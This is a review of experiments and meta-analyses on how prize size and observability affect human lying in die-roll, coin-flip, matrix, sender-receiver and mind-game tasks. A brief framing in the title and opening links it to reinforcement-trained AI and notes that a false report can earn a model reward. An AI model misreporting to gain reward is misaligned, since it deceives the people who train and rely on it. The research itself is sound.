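# Payoff size, observability and lying: cheating experiments and what they imply for reward-trained AI

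## How experiments measure lying, and what stakes and observability mean

Economists and psychologists study lying by giving people a piece of private information, paying them according to what they report about it, and comparing the reports with the truth or with what chance would produce. In most of these experiments, raising the prize for lying increases lying little or not at all, even though a larger prize gives people more reason to lie. In an influential exception, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) found more lying at higher prizes when nobody, including the experimenter, could ever prove a lie. Whether larger rewards lead to more lying is also a question for AI models that developers train by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour so that it earns more reward, because a false report can earn a model reward too.

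Most of the human evidence comes from five tasks, which differ in how much the participant can hide.

### The five tasks

The die-roll task is the most widely used. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran it at the end of unrelated sessions in a Zurich computer laboratory and described it in *Lies in Disguise* (2008). Each student got a six-sided die, and the experimenters stayed out of the room. On-screen instructions promised extra pay for filling in a questionnaire and told the student to roll the die to determine the amount. A one paid one Swiss franc (about 80 US cents at the time), a two paid two francs, and so on up to five, while a six paid nothing. The student rolled, remembered the number and typed it in. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions invited everyone to keep rolling, ostensibly to check that the die was fair. The extra rolls also meant that the number showing on the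 die at the end couldn't reveal whether a student had lied.

Such data can reveal lying in a group but can't identify individual liars. Of 389 first-time participants, 35 percent claimed five francs and 6.4 percent reported a six, which paid nothing. If everyone had been honest, each figure would have been about 16.7 percent. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi assumed that nobody would lie to earn less, so everyone who reported a six was honest. Since about one in six honest people would roll a six, they estimated that honest people made up about six times 6.4 percent of the group, or 39 percent. By similar arithmetic, they estimated that at most 22 percent would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. Others lied but claimed less than the maximum, since 27 percent reported four francs, well above the 16.7 percent expected from honest reporting.

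A coin flip has only two outcomes, a prize or nothing, so participants can't lie partially. As with the die roll, the experimenter learns only about the group. If 75 percent of people report the winning side, half of those who lost must have lied. Repeated flips give some evidence about individuals, since an honest person wins ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. The die roll and the coin flip are both *private-draw tasks*, in which only the participant sees a random outcome, then reports it and is paid according to the report. If the experimenter records the draw, the task becomes an *observed task*, and the experimenter can tell who lied.

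In the matrix task, which Mazar, Amir and Ariely introduced in 2008, participants get a sheet of number grids and must find the two numbers in each grid that add up to exactly 10. Time runs out before most people finish. Participants then count their solved grids, claim pay for each, and in the classic version shred the sheet. The experimenter doesn't know in advance how many grids honest people would solve, so a second group does the same task and has its answers checked. The difference between the two groups' averages measures the cheating. *Measuring lying aversion* (Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia, 2013) reports that the unchecked group in the original study claimed about 10 percent more solved problems than the checked group.

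Some versions of the matrix task can identify individual cheaters. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) describes designs in which an identification code, unknown to the participant, lets the experimenter match the worksheet to the claim. In another study, participants threw their tests into a recycling bin and the researchers retrieved them afterwards. The task is still a noisier measure of lying than a die roll, because a person can miscount or sincerely believe that a wrong pair is correct.

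In the sender-receiver game, from Gneezy (2005), a lie can cost another player money. Two options, A and B, pay the two players differently, and only the sender knows how. The sender tells the receiver either that A will earn the receiver more or that B will, and the receiver's choice then determines what both of them earn. The experimenter knows which message is false and so knows who lied, but the senders' intentions are less clear. Sutter (2009) found that some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver not to believe it. These senders are counted as honest even though they mean to deceive.

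In the mind game, a participant thinks of a number or colour, sees a random draw, and is paid for reporting that the two matched. Only the participant knows the original choice, so researchers can detect lying only as an excess of reported matches over chance. Jiang (2012), in *The Mind Game*, also used a payment procedure that hid participants' identities from the experimenter. Parra, in *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments*, used an online version in which participants thought of a colour and then drew one from ten boxes marked with question marks.

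In each of these tasks the *stakes* are how much more a person earns by lying than by telling the truth, and they usually vary from person to person. In the Zurich die roll, someone who rolled a one gains four francs by claiming five, and someone who rolled a four gains one. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia built a game around this variation. A sender sees a number from one to six, reports a number *r* to a receiver, and earns 10 + 2*r* whatever the receiver does. Reporting a six therefore gains 10 when the true number is one and 2 when it is five. Comparing lying rates across those cases doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, because a larger gain always requires a report further from the truth, which people may mind. The *stake response* is the change in lying when the stakes change and all else stays fixed. Experimenters get closer to it by keeping the same die roll and multiplying every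 payoff, as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi did when they tripled theirs.

### The standardized report

Comparing a Swiss die roll with an American coin flip takes a common scale. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, who pooled 90 studies, use a *standardized report*. Write π for the payoff that a report earns, E for the expected payoff from honest reporting, and π_max and π_min for the highest and lowest payoffs on offer. Then

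$$r = \frac{\pi - E}{\pi_{max} - E} \;\; \text{if } \pi \ge E, \qquad r = \frac{\pi - E}{E - \pi_{min}} \;\; \text{if } \pi < E.$$

A group scores 0 if it earns what honest reports would earn, 1 if everyone claims the maximum, and −1 if everyone claims the minimum. Suppose a die pays its face value and a group's reports average 4.085. Honest reports would average 3.5 and the maximum is 6, so the score is 0.585 divided by 2.5, or 0.234. Abeler and colleagues found the same average score across their pooled studies. The Zurich baseline scores higher, at about 0.41, because its reports average about 3.52 francs, where honest reports would average 2.5 and the maximum is 5.

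When an experiment has more than two outcomes, the score measures how much of the available money a group took, but it doesn't show how many people lied. For example, a score of 0.234 could result if 23.4 percent of people always claimed a six and everyone else told the truth, or if about 70 percent of people added a single point to any roll below six.

With two outcomes the ambiguity disappears, as long as nobody who draws the higher number reports the lower one. In one condition of their own experiments, Abeler and colleagues had each participant draw from 50 chips, 45 marked 4 and five marked 10, and paid the reported number in pounds. If everyone had been honest, about 10 percent would have reported a 10, but 45 percent did. The score is the excess of 0.35 divided by the 0.9 expected to draw a 4, or 0.39, which means about four in ten of those who drew a 4 claimed a 10. When the outcomes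 aren't equally likely, as here, the formula has to be applied to the group's average payoff, as Gerlach and colleagues do. Standardizing each report before averaging would give a perfectly honest group a score of −0.8 instead of 0.

### Three things "observable" can mean

Researchers call a lie observable in at least three senses, and an experiment can change one of them while leaving the others alone.

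Observability, in the plainest sense, means that the experimenter sees the draw. Abeler and colleagues had participants draw a numbered chip on a computer, which recorded the result. To keep participants anonymous, they let them sit wherever they liked, left an envelope of ten one-pound coins on each desk, and told them to take as many coins as their chip's number and leave. The researchers could work out the number reported at each desk from the coins left behind and compare it with the recorded draw, but nobody could tell who had sat there.

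The experimenter may instead see only the report. In the ordinary die roll, a participant reports a number to someone who knows their name and can judge a claim of five francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also ran a double-anonymous version, in which the experimenter could not link a claim to a participant. Participants took their winnings from an envelope of five coins, sealed the rest in a second envelope, and dropped it into a box by the door. In *Observability and lying*, Fries, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) varied how visible the draw and the report were within a single study.

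Finally, a record may exist that could expose the lie, whether or not anyone has looked at it. The coded worksheets and the tests in the recycling bin were such records, though the participants did not know it. A registered trial called *Honesty & Observability* studies the effect of having such a record. Participants draw from numbered folders, and the researchers set the share of folders that let them recover the true draw.

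A private die roll is supposed to leave no record, but a hidden camera could still film it. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi worked hard to keep participants from suspecting that they were being watched. In the envelope version, they even let participants pick their own envelope from a box so that nobody would fear hidden marks. They still concede that some participants may have worried about detection, which is reasonable given what happened to the tests in the recycling bin. If that worry grows with the amount of money involved, it would discourage lying as the larger prize encourages it, and the two effects could cancel.

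In a mind game, participants only think of a colour, so no camera, log or witness can contradict what they report. Parra's *The impact of lying aversion and prosociality on cheating* uses a five-colour mind game to give participants more privacy than the standard die roll does.

People can still suspect a lie that they cannot prove. In the chip experiment above, 45 percent of people reported a ten and only about 10 percent can have drawn one, so close to four in five of those claims were false. Anyone who saw a ten reported under a person's name had good reason to doubt it, even without evidence against that particular person. The same is true of a named claim of a match in a mind game. The table shows which kind of visibility each design keeps.

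| Design | Experimenter sees the draw | Experimenter can tie the report to a person | A record could expose the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll, baseline | No | Yes | Not by design, but a participant may suspect one |
| Die roll, double-anonymous | No | No | Not by design, but a participant may suspect one |
| Computerized draw with coins on the desk | Yes | No | Yes, for a desk but not for a name |
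| Matrix task with hidden codes | The true score, afterwards | Yes, to a worksheet | Yes, without the participant's knowledge |
| Jiang's mind game | No | No | No, and none could exist |

None of these designs penalizes lying. Gerlach and colleagues analyzed only experiments in which nobody could punish dishonesty, including tasks where the experimenter knew exactly who had lied. Since a lie can be observed without being punished, *detection probability* will refer here to the chance that someone catches a lie and penalizes it.

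### The money-maximizing benchmark

The standard economic prediction, which goes back to Becker (1968), is that people misreport whenever dishonesty brings a larger material gain than honesty, regardless of principle. If the detection probability is zero, someone who cares only for money picks the report that pays most, whatever the true draw. Tripling every payoff doesn't change which report that is, so the size of the prize doesn't matter either. In private-draw tasks and mind games the benchmark is therefore a standardized report of 1, whether the prize is ten cents or fifty dollars. This benchmark doesn't carry over directly to the sender-receiver game, where the best message depends on whether the receiver will believe it.

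Some people may report less than the maximum because they don't want to look greedy, not because they are honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested this by letting 34 people choose a payment between zero and five francs without rolling a die, so nobody had to lie to get the maximum. Twenty-nine took five francs, four took four and one took one. On the die-roll scale, those choices would score about 0.91. The sample is small, but it suggests that reluctance to take the maximum explains only a little of the gap between 1 and the scores that die rolls produce.

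The benchmark also predicts that stakes have no effect, since people who already claim the maximum cannot claim more. The evidence against it is therefore the level of the flat line, 0.234, rather than its flatness. The everyday expectation that larger prizes lead to more lies is based on a different model, in which each person has a *lying cost*, a distaste for lying whether or not anyone finds out, and lies once the prize exceeds it. If that cost stays fixed while the prize grows, more and more people should lie.

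## What pooled data say about payoff size

Pooled experiments show at most a weak version of that pattern. Abeler and colleagues assembled the largest collection of private-draw experiments, with 429 treatments from 90 studies and more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. (A treatment is one experimental condition, such as a die roll with a five-dollar top prize.) The maximum gain from misreporting ranged from about ten cents to 50 dollars, and the average report was much the same at both ends.

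### What one more dollar does

Abeler and colleagues included only experiments in which people report on a random draw and the experimenter doesn't know the true answer. They therefore included die rolls, coin flips and mind games, but not sender-receiver games or matrix tasks. For each treatment, they measured the stakes as the difference in pay between the best-paid and worst-paid reports, converted to 2015 US dollars adjusted for purchasing power and multiplied by the participant's chance of being paid. A 20-dollar prize that goes to one participant in ten therefore counts as two dollars.

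The average standardized report of 0.234 depends on how the data are weighted. Abeler and colleagues count every decision equally, so someone who reports 40 coin flips has 40 times the influence of someone who reports one. People also lie less in repeated tasks, by about 0.12 on the standardized scale. If every participant counts equally, the average rises to 0.321, where 1 is the money-maximizing benchmark. With that weighting, people forgo about two-thirds of the available gains rather than three-quarters.

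Few individuals reach that benchmark either. In experiments where people reported a long series of coin flips, only 3.6 percent claimed a win every time, so nearly everyone could have earned more by lying more.

Abeler and colleagues estimated in two ways how reports change with payoff size. Across all 429 treatments, one more dollar was associated with a standardized report 0.005 lower, after adjusting for country, type of participant, method of randomization and several other features. Within the 11 studies that varied the payoff across their own treatments (94 treatments and 7,896 participants), one more dollar was associated with a report 0.003 higher.

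Both numbers measure the effect of a single extra dollar, which is partly why they look negligible. At the within-study slope, raising the prize from $1 to $50 adds 49 × 0.003, or about 0.15, to the average. In a coin-flip experiment, that would mean about 15 of every 100 people who lose the flip would tell the truth for $1 but lie for $50. The increase is small compared with the 0.77 gap between the average and everyone lying maximally. Closing that gap would require raising the prize by about $255 if the relationship stayed linear, which nobody has tested. But 0.15 is nearly two-thirds of the 0.234 average. "Raising the payoff barely raises lying" is therefore a fair summary for a change of a few dollars, but a less safe one for a change of $50.

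Over the same range, the between-study slope implies a drop of about 0.25, which would make an average group almost perfectly honest. A 50-dollar prize is unlikely to have that effect. More likely, the high-paying studies differ from the others in ways the adjustments missed, or the relationship isn't linear.

Based on the standard errors, the 95 percent interval for the within-study slope is about 0.001 to 0.005 per dollar, or 0.05 to 0.25 over 49 dollars. For the between-study slope it is about −0.007 to −0.003 per dollar. Both intervals treat participants as independent, although people in the same study share a laboratory, instructions and often a university. When Abeler and colleagues allowed for this in the between-study comparison, the standard error tripled and the interval widened to include zero. They didn't report the same check for the within-study slope, which is based on only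 11 studies, so its interval is probably too narrow as well.

The pooled data also include little evidence on large payoffs, where it matters most. Participants could gain at most 4.48 dollars on average. Since stakes can't be negative, no more than 22 percent of participants can have faced stakes of 20 dollars or more, and the real share must be well below that unless nearly everyone else's stakes were close to zero. The 50-dollar top of the range comes from Kajackaite and Gneezy, whose study contributed 17 of the 429 treatments across all its payoff levels. A few treatments with unusually large payoffs can change the slope of a fitted line a great deal, so the estimated slopes depend heavily on them.

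To test for an effect of stakes without assuming it was linear, Abeler and colleagues took the treatments with six equally likely outcomes, about a third of their data, and sorted them into four groups from lowest to highest stakes. The pattern of reports didn't differ systematically between the groups. In all four, people reported the second-highest outcome more than one time in six, the rate expected by chance, so partial lying occurred at high stakes as well as low ones.

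Students' reports average about 0.095 higher than those of the general population. At the within-study rate, the prize would have to rise by about $32 to produce the same difference. Country averages range from about 0.1 to 0.5. Lying varies more with who takes part and how the task works than with the size of the prize, at least over the prizes that researchers have offered.

The pooled slope may also mask a difference between tasks. About 17 percent of participants played mind games, in which no evidence of the truth can exist. The regression allows for more lying in those games than in other tasks, but it fits a single stake effect for both. If larger prizes increased lying only in mind games, the other 83 percent would dilute the effect, and the pooled slope could still be close to zero.

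### Why comparisons between studies can mislead

Comparisons between studies can create a false stake effect or hide a real one. Suppose one team runs coin flips in a university laboratory for five dollars and another runs them on the street for fifty cents. If the students lie more, lying will appear to rise with the prize, even if neither group would have behaved differently for ten times the money. Gerlach and colleagues did find that standardized reports in coin-flip tasks were 25 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratory ones. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded, such as setting, age or nationality.

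Randomizing the payoff within a study removes the problem, since the same kind of people then do the same task for different amounts. But as Abeler and colleagues point out, a team that varies the payoff and finds no effect may have trouble publishing, so the published within-study effects may be too large. The between-study comparison suffers less from this bias because most of the studies in it were about something else, and their publication didn't depend on the payoff's effect.

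The two approaches also cover different experiments. To see how much that could matter, Abeler and colleagues drew 94 treatments at random from the full set, reran the between-study regression on them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The slope was above 0.003 in 28 percent of the draws. The two estimates could therefore have opposite signs simply because they come from different sets of treatments. Abeler and colleagues consider both informative, and neither suggests that a few more dollars would bring people close to maximal lying.

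### An effect in one task out of four

Gerlach and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2018 and included sender-receiver games and matrix tasks, which the other meta-analysis had left out. They kept only one-shot, anonymous experiments with real rewards. Their abstract reports 565 experiments, but the analysis covers 558, from 130 articles, with 44,050 choices. Many of the die rolls and coin flips also appear in Abeler and colleagues' collection, so agreement between the two meta-analyses on those tasks isn't independent confirmation.

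Gerlach and colleagues estimated the effect of the largest possible gain separately for each task, adjusting for the setting, the participants, whether the experimenter used deception, and the harm to other people. They also looked separately at 33 studies that randomly assigned participants to a higher or lower payoff and kept everything else the same. For each study, they subtracted the standardized report in the lowest-paying condition from that in the highest-paying one, then averaged the differences by task. In the table, "coin flip" means any random draw with two outcomes and "die roll" any draw with more than two, whatever object the participants used. The average reports exclude 50 experiments in which participants were reminded about honesty or told how others had behaved.

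| Task | Experiments | Average standardized report | Change per extra dollar, across experiments | Higher payoff, randomized studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 165 | 0.51 | about +0.01 | More lying |
| Coin flip | 163 | 0.31 | +0.0046 | No effect found |
| Die roll | 129 | 0.30 | about 0 | No effect found |
| Matrix task | 101 | 0.17 | about 0 | No effect found |

In the coin-flip row, each extra dollar went with 0.46 percentage points more lying across all experiments, which would add up to about 23 points between one dollar and 50. The effect disappeared among the studies that randomized the payoff. Most likely, the better-paid coin flips differed from the worse-paid ones in some other way that affected lying. The effect could also be real but missed because there were too few randomized studies, with 33 spread over four tasks, or about eight per task.

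In the regression on sender-receiver games, each extra dollar for the sender went with about one percentage point more false messages, and randomized increases also led to more lying. But in the same regression, each extra dollar that the receiver could lose went with about one percentage point fewer false messages. In many of these games, the receiver loses whatever the sender gains, so doubling all the payoffs raises both amounts, and on these estimates the two effects would roughly cancel. The stake effect in sender-receiver games is therefore the effect of raising the sender's gain while the receiver's loss stays fixed.

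This suggests that senders who care about the receiver weigh one person's gain against another's loss, as they would even if taking the money required no lie. Raising only the sender's gain makes the trade more attractive. In a typical die-roll task, the money comes from a research budget and there is no identifiable victim, so there is no such trade. Gerlach and colleagues leave the question open, and one of their results fits this explanation poorly. If it were right, bigger increases in the gain should produce bigger increases in lying. Across the 33 randomized studies, neither the number of dollars added nor the factor by which the payoff grew predicted how much lying changed. Gerlach and colleagues concluded that something other than the size of the reward must explain the effect. However, most of the studies used tasks or payoffs that differed in many details, and a regression with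 33 points can easily miss a real relationship.

Fear of exposure can't by itself explain why payoff size affects lying differently across tasks, though it could still matter within a given task. If people held back at high stakes for fear of being found out, they should hold back most in the sender-receiver game, where the experimenter knows who lied. Yet that game is the only one of the four tasks in which higher payoffs clearly increased lying.

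A later meta-analysis also found a stake effect where lying affects another person's money. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 treatments in which groups could lie for a shared profit, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. In the most common design, two people roll a die one after the other and earn money only if they report the same number, with higher matching numbers paying more. Groups lied more when the financial incentives were high. A lie here benefits the partner, whereas in a sender-receiver game it usually hurts the receiver. Leib and colleagues argue that concern for others encourages lying in groups, while the wish to look honest restrains it. If so, a larger prize gives a group member a better excuse to lie as well as a larger reward. However, the estimate comes from comparing treatments with different designs, so it has the same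 weakness as the coin-flip association.

### The trouble with averaging unlike experiments

In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that examines the reliability of behavioural research, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticised Gerlach and colleagues' finding that 52 percent of people lie in die-roll tasks and only 30 percent in coin-flip tasks. They argued that the experiments behind the two averages differ so much that we can learn nothing about dice and coins by comparing them.

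Part of their case concerned studies that the meta-analysis had coded as showing 100 percent lying. In one, participants could roll a die in front of the experimenter and win two euros for a particular number, or roll it in private and win one euro. The private game makes little sense for anyone who doesn't mean to cheat, and the 100 percent estimate covered only the 47 percent of participants who chose it. In another study, 60 people each flipped a coin four times and reported the number of tails. By chance, about four of them should have had no tails, but nobody reported that result. Gerlach and colleagues had estimated the share of liars from the lowest outcome alone, so about four missing reports produced a lying rate of 100 percent.

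The example with the widest consequences is a paper in which people in 16 countries flipped a coin in private and received a Lindt chocolate if they reported the winning side. The experiment had three versions, and the meta-analysis counted each version in each country separately, so the paper supplied 48 of the 163 coin-flip experiments. On average, 18 percent of people in those 48 experiments lied. Joe and colleagues calculated that counting the paper once would raise the coin-flip average from 30 to 35 percent and remove nearly a quarter of the gap between coins and dice. Without calling the original choice wrong, they argued that there is no correct number of chocolate studies, so an average that depends on that number has no clear meaning.

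Gerlach and colleagues replied that the post dealt with the rate of liars, while their main measure was the standardized report. They accepted that the rate becomes unreliable when few people can be expected to draw the lowest outcome. They also acknowledged that they had miscoded two conditions of one study and should have excluded the one that let participants choose their game, and they sent the journal a corrected data file. After the corrections and some stricter inclusion rules, they still found 50 percent lying in die-roll tasks and 30 percent in coin-flip tasks. The gap was 20 points, compared with the 22 they had first reported. They agreed that only controlled experiments could establish what caused it.

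Joe and colleagues did not examine the stake estimates, but their argument applies to some of them. The 48 experiments with a chocolate as the prize had low stakes and little lying, so they will pull down the low end of any line drawn through the coin-flip data, which makes the line steeper. The association of 0.46 points per dollar may therefore partly reflect how often one paper appears in the data. Rerunning the regression with the 48 entries merged would show how much. Abeler and colleagues' estimates are less vulnerable to this problem. The same paper supplies 48 of their 429 treatments, but only 1,440 of their 44,390 participants, and they weight by decisions, not by treatments. The randomized comparisons are even less vulnerable. Each compares a high payoff with a low one within the same study, so a chocolate experiment with one prize contributes nothing to them.

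### Missing results

Randomization doesn't prevent bias from unpublished results. If journals prefer striking findings, small experiments will be published mainly when chance has made their results extreme. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of this in almost all their measures of lying. The standard corrections lowered the average standardized report for die rolls and, more strongly, for matrix tasks. For sender-receiver games one correction raised it, and for coin flips the changes were marginal. These corrections adjust estimates of how much people lie on average, but not estimates of how an extra dollar affects lying.

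Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, argued that the standardized report is poorly suited to detecting publication bias. Researchers and editors choose what to publish based on the result of a hypothesis test, such as whether people lied more after one set of instructions than after another. Converting the results to standardized reports discards much of the evidence about whether a test only just reached statistical significance.

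Bartoš therefore went back to the original articles and extracted 286 test results from 99 of the 130. Of these, 193 were significant at the usual 5 percent level, with a noticeable cluster just past the threshold. Bartoš used the distribution of the significant results to estimate that only about 8 percent of all the tests researchers ran, including those they never reported, were significant. If the significant experiments were repeated exactly, about 38 percent would succeed, with an interval from 26 to 49 percent. Of the 61 articles with several tests, 11 had results too uniformly successful to be plausible. One person did all the coding, which could have introduced bias, but replacing a quarter of the results with simulated ones from well-run studies didn't materially change the conclusions.

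These figures cover tests of every kind of hypothesis about dishonesty, including some from tasks outside the four in the meta-analysis, so they can't show how biased the stake estimates are. They do give reason to distrust a small positive effect that rests on a few published comparisons, such as the sender-receiver result. If Abeler and colleagues are right about the direction of the bias, the true response to an extra dollar is closer to zero than their within-study slope of 0.003.

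The bias could also favor findings of no effect. Economists expected larger prizes to produce more lying, so a finding that they don't was surprising, and surprising findings are easy to publish. Journals still accept null results. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026), in the *European Economic Review*, reports that changing the stakes of a die roll made no difference to lying in a broad online sample from the United Kingdom.

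## Experiments that raise the payoff and leave the rest alone

Most experiments that randomly assign people to a larger or smaller prize find little difference in lying, but many are too small to rule out a substantial effect. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payoffs of the Zurich die roll for half the students in some sessions, so the best report paid them 15 francs (about 12 dollars) instead of five. The other half played for the usual amounts in the same sessions, so differences in recruitment or the preceding experiment could not bias the comparison. On the standardized scale, the 80 students with the larger payoffs scored 0.34 and the 79 others scored 0.41.

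Each group had about 80 people, too few to tell whether the larger prize reduced or increased lying. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.12. Results also varied among baseline students who did exactly the same task. Across three sets of sessions, 27.5, 39 and 42 percent of them claimed the maximum. That spread of about 15 points is twice the gap between the students with tripled payoffs and their comparison group.

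The estimated share of honest people was even less stable. Two of the 79 students with ordinary payoffs reported a six, which paid nothing, compared with nine of the 80 with tripled payoffs. Multiplying each share by six, as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi did for their main sample, gives an estimate of 15 percent honest in the first group and 68 percent in the second. The difference probably arose because a few more people happened to roll a six in the second group, not because an extra ten francs made half the students honest.

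Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi offered two explanations for the lack of a clear effect. Larger payoffs might make lying more attractive but also make it feel worse, so the two changes cancel out. Or people's reluctance to lie might not depend on the amount. They also noted that tripling the payoffs wasn't a very large change.

### Raising the prize 500-fold

In *High stakes*, Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018) tested a much wider range of prizes with far more people. They recruited 2,015 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned each a top prize of 10 cents, 50 cents, 5 dollars or 50 dollars. Participants played ten rounds of a mind game in which they thought of heads or tails, tossed a coin in private and reported whether the toss matched their guess. Honest people would report five matches on average.

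Rahwan (2022) gives one reason for the wide range in *Dishonesty*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study. Rahwan was also trying to replicate a well-known experiment on bankers' honesty, with slightly different rewards, and wanted to know whether such differences could affect the results.

| Top prize | Average matches reported | Share of misses claimed as matches | Share of winnings that donors gave away |
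|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 6.08 | 22% | 63% |
| $0.50 | 6.19 | 24% | 58% |
| $5 | 6.48 | 30% | 49% |
| $50 | 6.37 | 27% | 43% |

The third column is calculated on the assumption that nobody reported a match as a miss. Written as a fraction, it is also the standardized report. Raising the prize from 10 cents to 50 dollars increased the score by about 0.06, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.10. Lying rose with the prize, but people still reported most of their misses truthfully.

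Rahwan and colleagues describe the increase as less than 5 percent, because the average number of matches rose from 6.08 to 6.37. This understates the effect, since people would get five matches by luck. The number of matches above five rose from 1.08 to 1.37, or by 27 percent. They also report that each tenfold increase in the prize added only 0.05 matches. However, their regression uses the natural logarithm of the prize, so its coefficient of 0.055 implies about 0.13 matches for a tenfold increase, which is still small but more than twice the figure they report.

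The 50-dollar prize also had an expected value of at most 10 dollars. The software compared each participant's matches with those of another participant chosen at random, and only people who had at least as many entered a lottery, which one in five won. The expected value was still high for a ten-minute task on a platform where the typical worker would accept 1.40 dollars an hour, by one estimate that Rahwan and colleagues cite. The comparison with another participant gave everyone an extra reason to exaggerate, even when the prize was 10 cents.

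Participants' donations suggest that they noticed the size of the prize, so inattention is unlikely to explain the small response. After the coin flips, participants could promise part of any winnings to charity. About a third did so at every prize level, but the share they gave fell from 63 percent at 10 cents to 43 percent at 50 dollars. Rahwan and colleagues attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have resisted a temptation feel entitled to be less generous afterwards. A simpler explanation is that giving away half of 50 dollars costs more than giving away half of 10 cents, but Rahwan and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since earlier experiments found that the amount at stake had little effect on generosity.

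The study also provides some evidence on whether lying for more money feels worse. Participants rated how moral, virtuous, dishonest and unethical they felt on a five-point scale. When the prize was 10 cents, those who claimed all ten matches rated themselves 0.59 points less moral than those who claimed five or fewer. At 50 dollars, the gap was 0.83 points. The larger gap at 50 dollars fits Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's first explanation, but the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance.

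### Other people and other tasks

Laboratory experiments usually use students, who may have unusual attitudes to small sums of money. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* reports a null result from a broader group of people in the United Kingdom, which makes it less likely that such results are peculiar to students.

von Loessl, Bühren and colleagues (2024), in *Would you lie about your mother's birthday?*, studied 2,689 German adults who make decisions for their households. Some of them earned money by entering their mother's date of birth, with 50 cents for each day of the month and 10 cents for each month of the year. The 31st of December therefore paid the most, 16.70 euros. In one group of 221 people, each had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the payment. Another group of 119 had the same chance of receiving ten times as much, up to 167 euros. A third group, also of 119,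 was certain to receive the original amount.

These groups separate the size of the prize from the chance of getting it, which experiments with lotteries often fail to do. Von Loessl and colleagues found that neither made much difference to lying. People lied only a little overall, and only when real money was available. Unlike the result of a private draw, a birthday is in official records, although the researchers didn't have them. Still, the result suggests that the weak response to stakes isn't limited to dice and coins.

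### How much a null result can hide

An experiment's *statistical power* is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study with low power will often find no significant difference even when the prize does change behaviour.

Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo (2026) registered a trial, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, that shows how demanding it is to change only the payoff. They planned to recruit 1,250 people on Prolific, an online research platform, between 24 April and 1 May 2026, and assign 250 to each of five groups. Participants roll a die and report the result, and the researchers count any share of fives above one in six as lying. Two groups play for real prizes, one for 1 dollar and the other for 10 dollars, and two more play for hypothetical prizes of the same sizes. The last group plays for no prize, and its participants read only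 that they win if they report the winning number. The registry listed no results in May 2026.

The researchers calculated that the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points between two groups. The table shows what that difference would mean if 35 percent of people, the same share that claimed the maximum in Zurich, report a five when the prize is 1 dollar. The middle column gives the implied lying rate among people who rolled another number, which would be 22 percent at 1 dollar.

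| Share reporting a five at $10 | Lying rate among those who didn't roll one | Chance that the trial detects the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 26% | 11% |
| 41% | 29% | 28% |
| 44% | 33% | 54% |
| 47% | 36% | 78% |

If the larger prize raised the lying rate from 22 to 29 percent, an increase of almost a third, the trial would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. It could fail to detect even an increase to 36 percent about one time in five.

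The pooled data predict an even smaller increase. At Abeler and colleagues' within-study rate, nine extra dollars would add 0.027 to the standardized report, or about two more reported fives per hundred people. Detecting that with 80 percent power would take roughly 7,000 people in each group. A null result from 250 would therefore be evidence against a large effect of the prize, but it would barely test the pooled estimate.

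The same calculation applies to older experiments. With about 80 people in each group, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi needed a difference of around 21 points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Rahwan and colleagues could detect much smaller changes because they had about 500 people at each prize level and ten coin flips from each person. But repeated flips also make an individual's lies easier to suspect, so people who worry about appearances may lie less.

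The hypothetical groups in the new trial test whether money causes the lying at all. If people exaggerate just as much for an imaginary prize, or for the satisfaction of winning, it would be less surprising that raising a real prize has little effect. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy argues that economists rely too heavily on paying participants. Small payments can weaken people's existing motives, and very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. In the German birthday experiment, people lied only for real money, which gives some reason to expect a difference between real and imaginary prizes.

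The researchers also plan to record whether participants click the link to the die and whether they leave the survey page. Someone who never rolls the die has no true result to weigh against the prize. Some of these people may enter a number just to finish quickly, which would weaken any measured response to the stakes.

### When larger prizes reduce lying

In some experiments, dishonesty does change with the payoff. Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017), in *The wages of dishonesty*, paid online workers in India according to how many heads they reported from six coin flips. Dishonesty increased as the payment rose from 50 cents to 3 dollars per reported head, then declined as it rose to 5 dollars. The largest amounts exceeded what these workers usually earned in a day, so the stakes were unusually high for them.

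Balasubramanian and colleagues explain this hump with two assumptions. People judge their earnings against a reference point, such as a normal day's pay, and each additional false head troubles them more than the one before. Suppose a worker hopes to make 15 dollars. At 50 cents a head, even six heads would pay only 3 dollars, so the worker can't reach the target by lying. At 3 dollars a head, the worker needs five heads, which is two more than an honest person gets on average. At 5 dollars a head, three are enough, so the average worker doesn't have to lie. This worker would therefore lie most at the middle payment.

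Surveys and simulations in the study support this account. Alternatively, the workers may have thought someone was more likely to check an expensive claim. Both explanations predict a decline at the top of the range, but only the second depends on what people believe about detection.

If the response to stakes is hump-shaped, an experiment with two prizes can be misleading. It will show more lying at the higher prize if both amounts are below the peak, less if both are above it, and perhaps no difference if they are on opposite sides of it. Rahwan and colleagues' averages also peak before the highest prize, with 6.48 matches at 5 dollars and 6.37 at 50. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, so their results are consistent with either a hump or a response that levels off.

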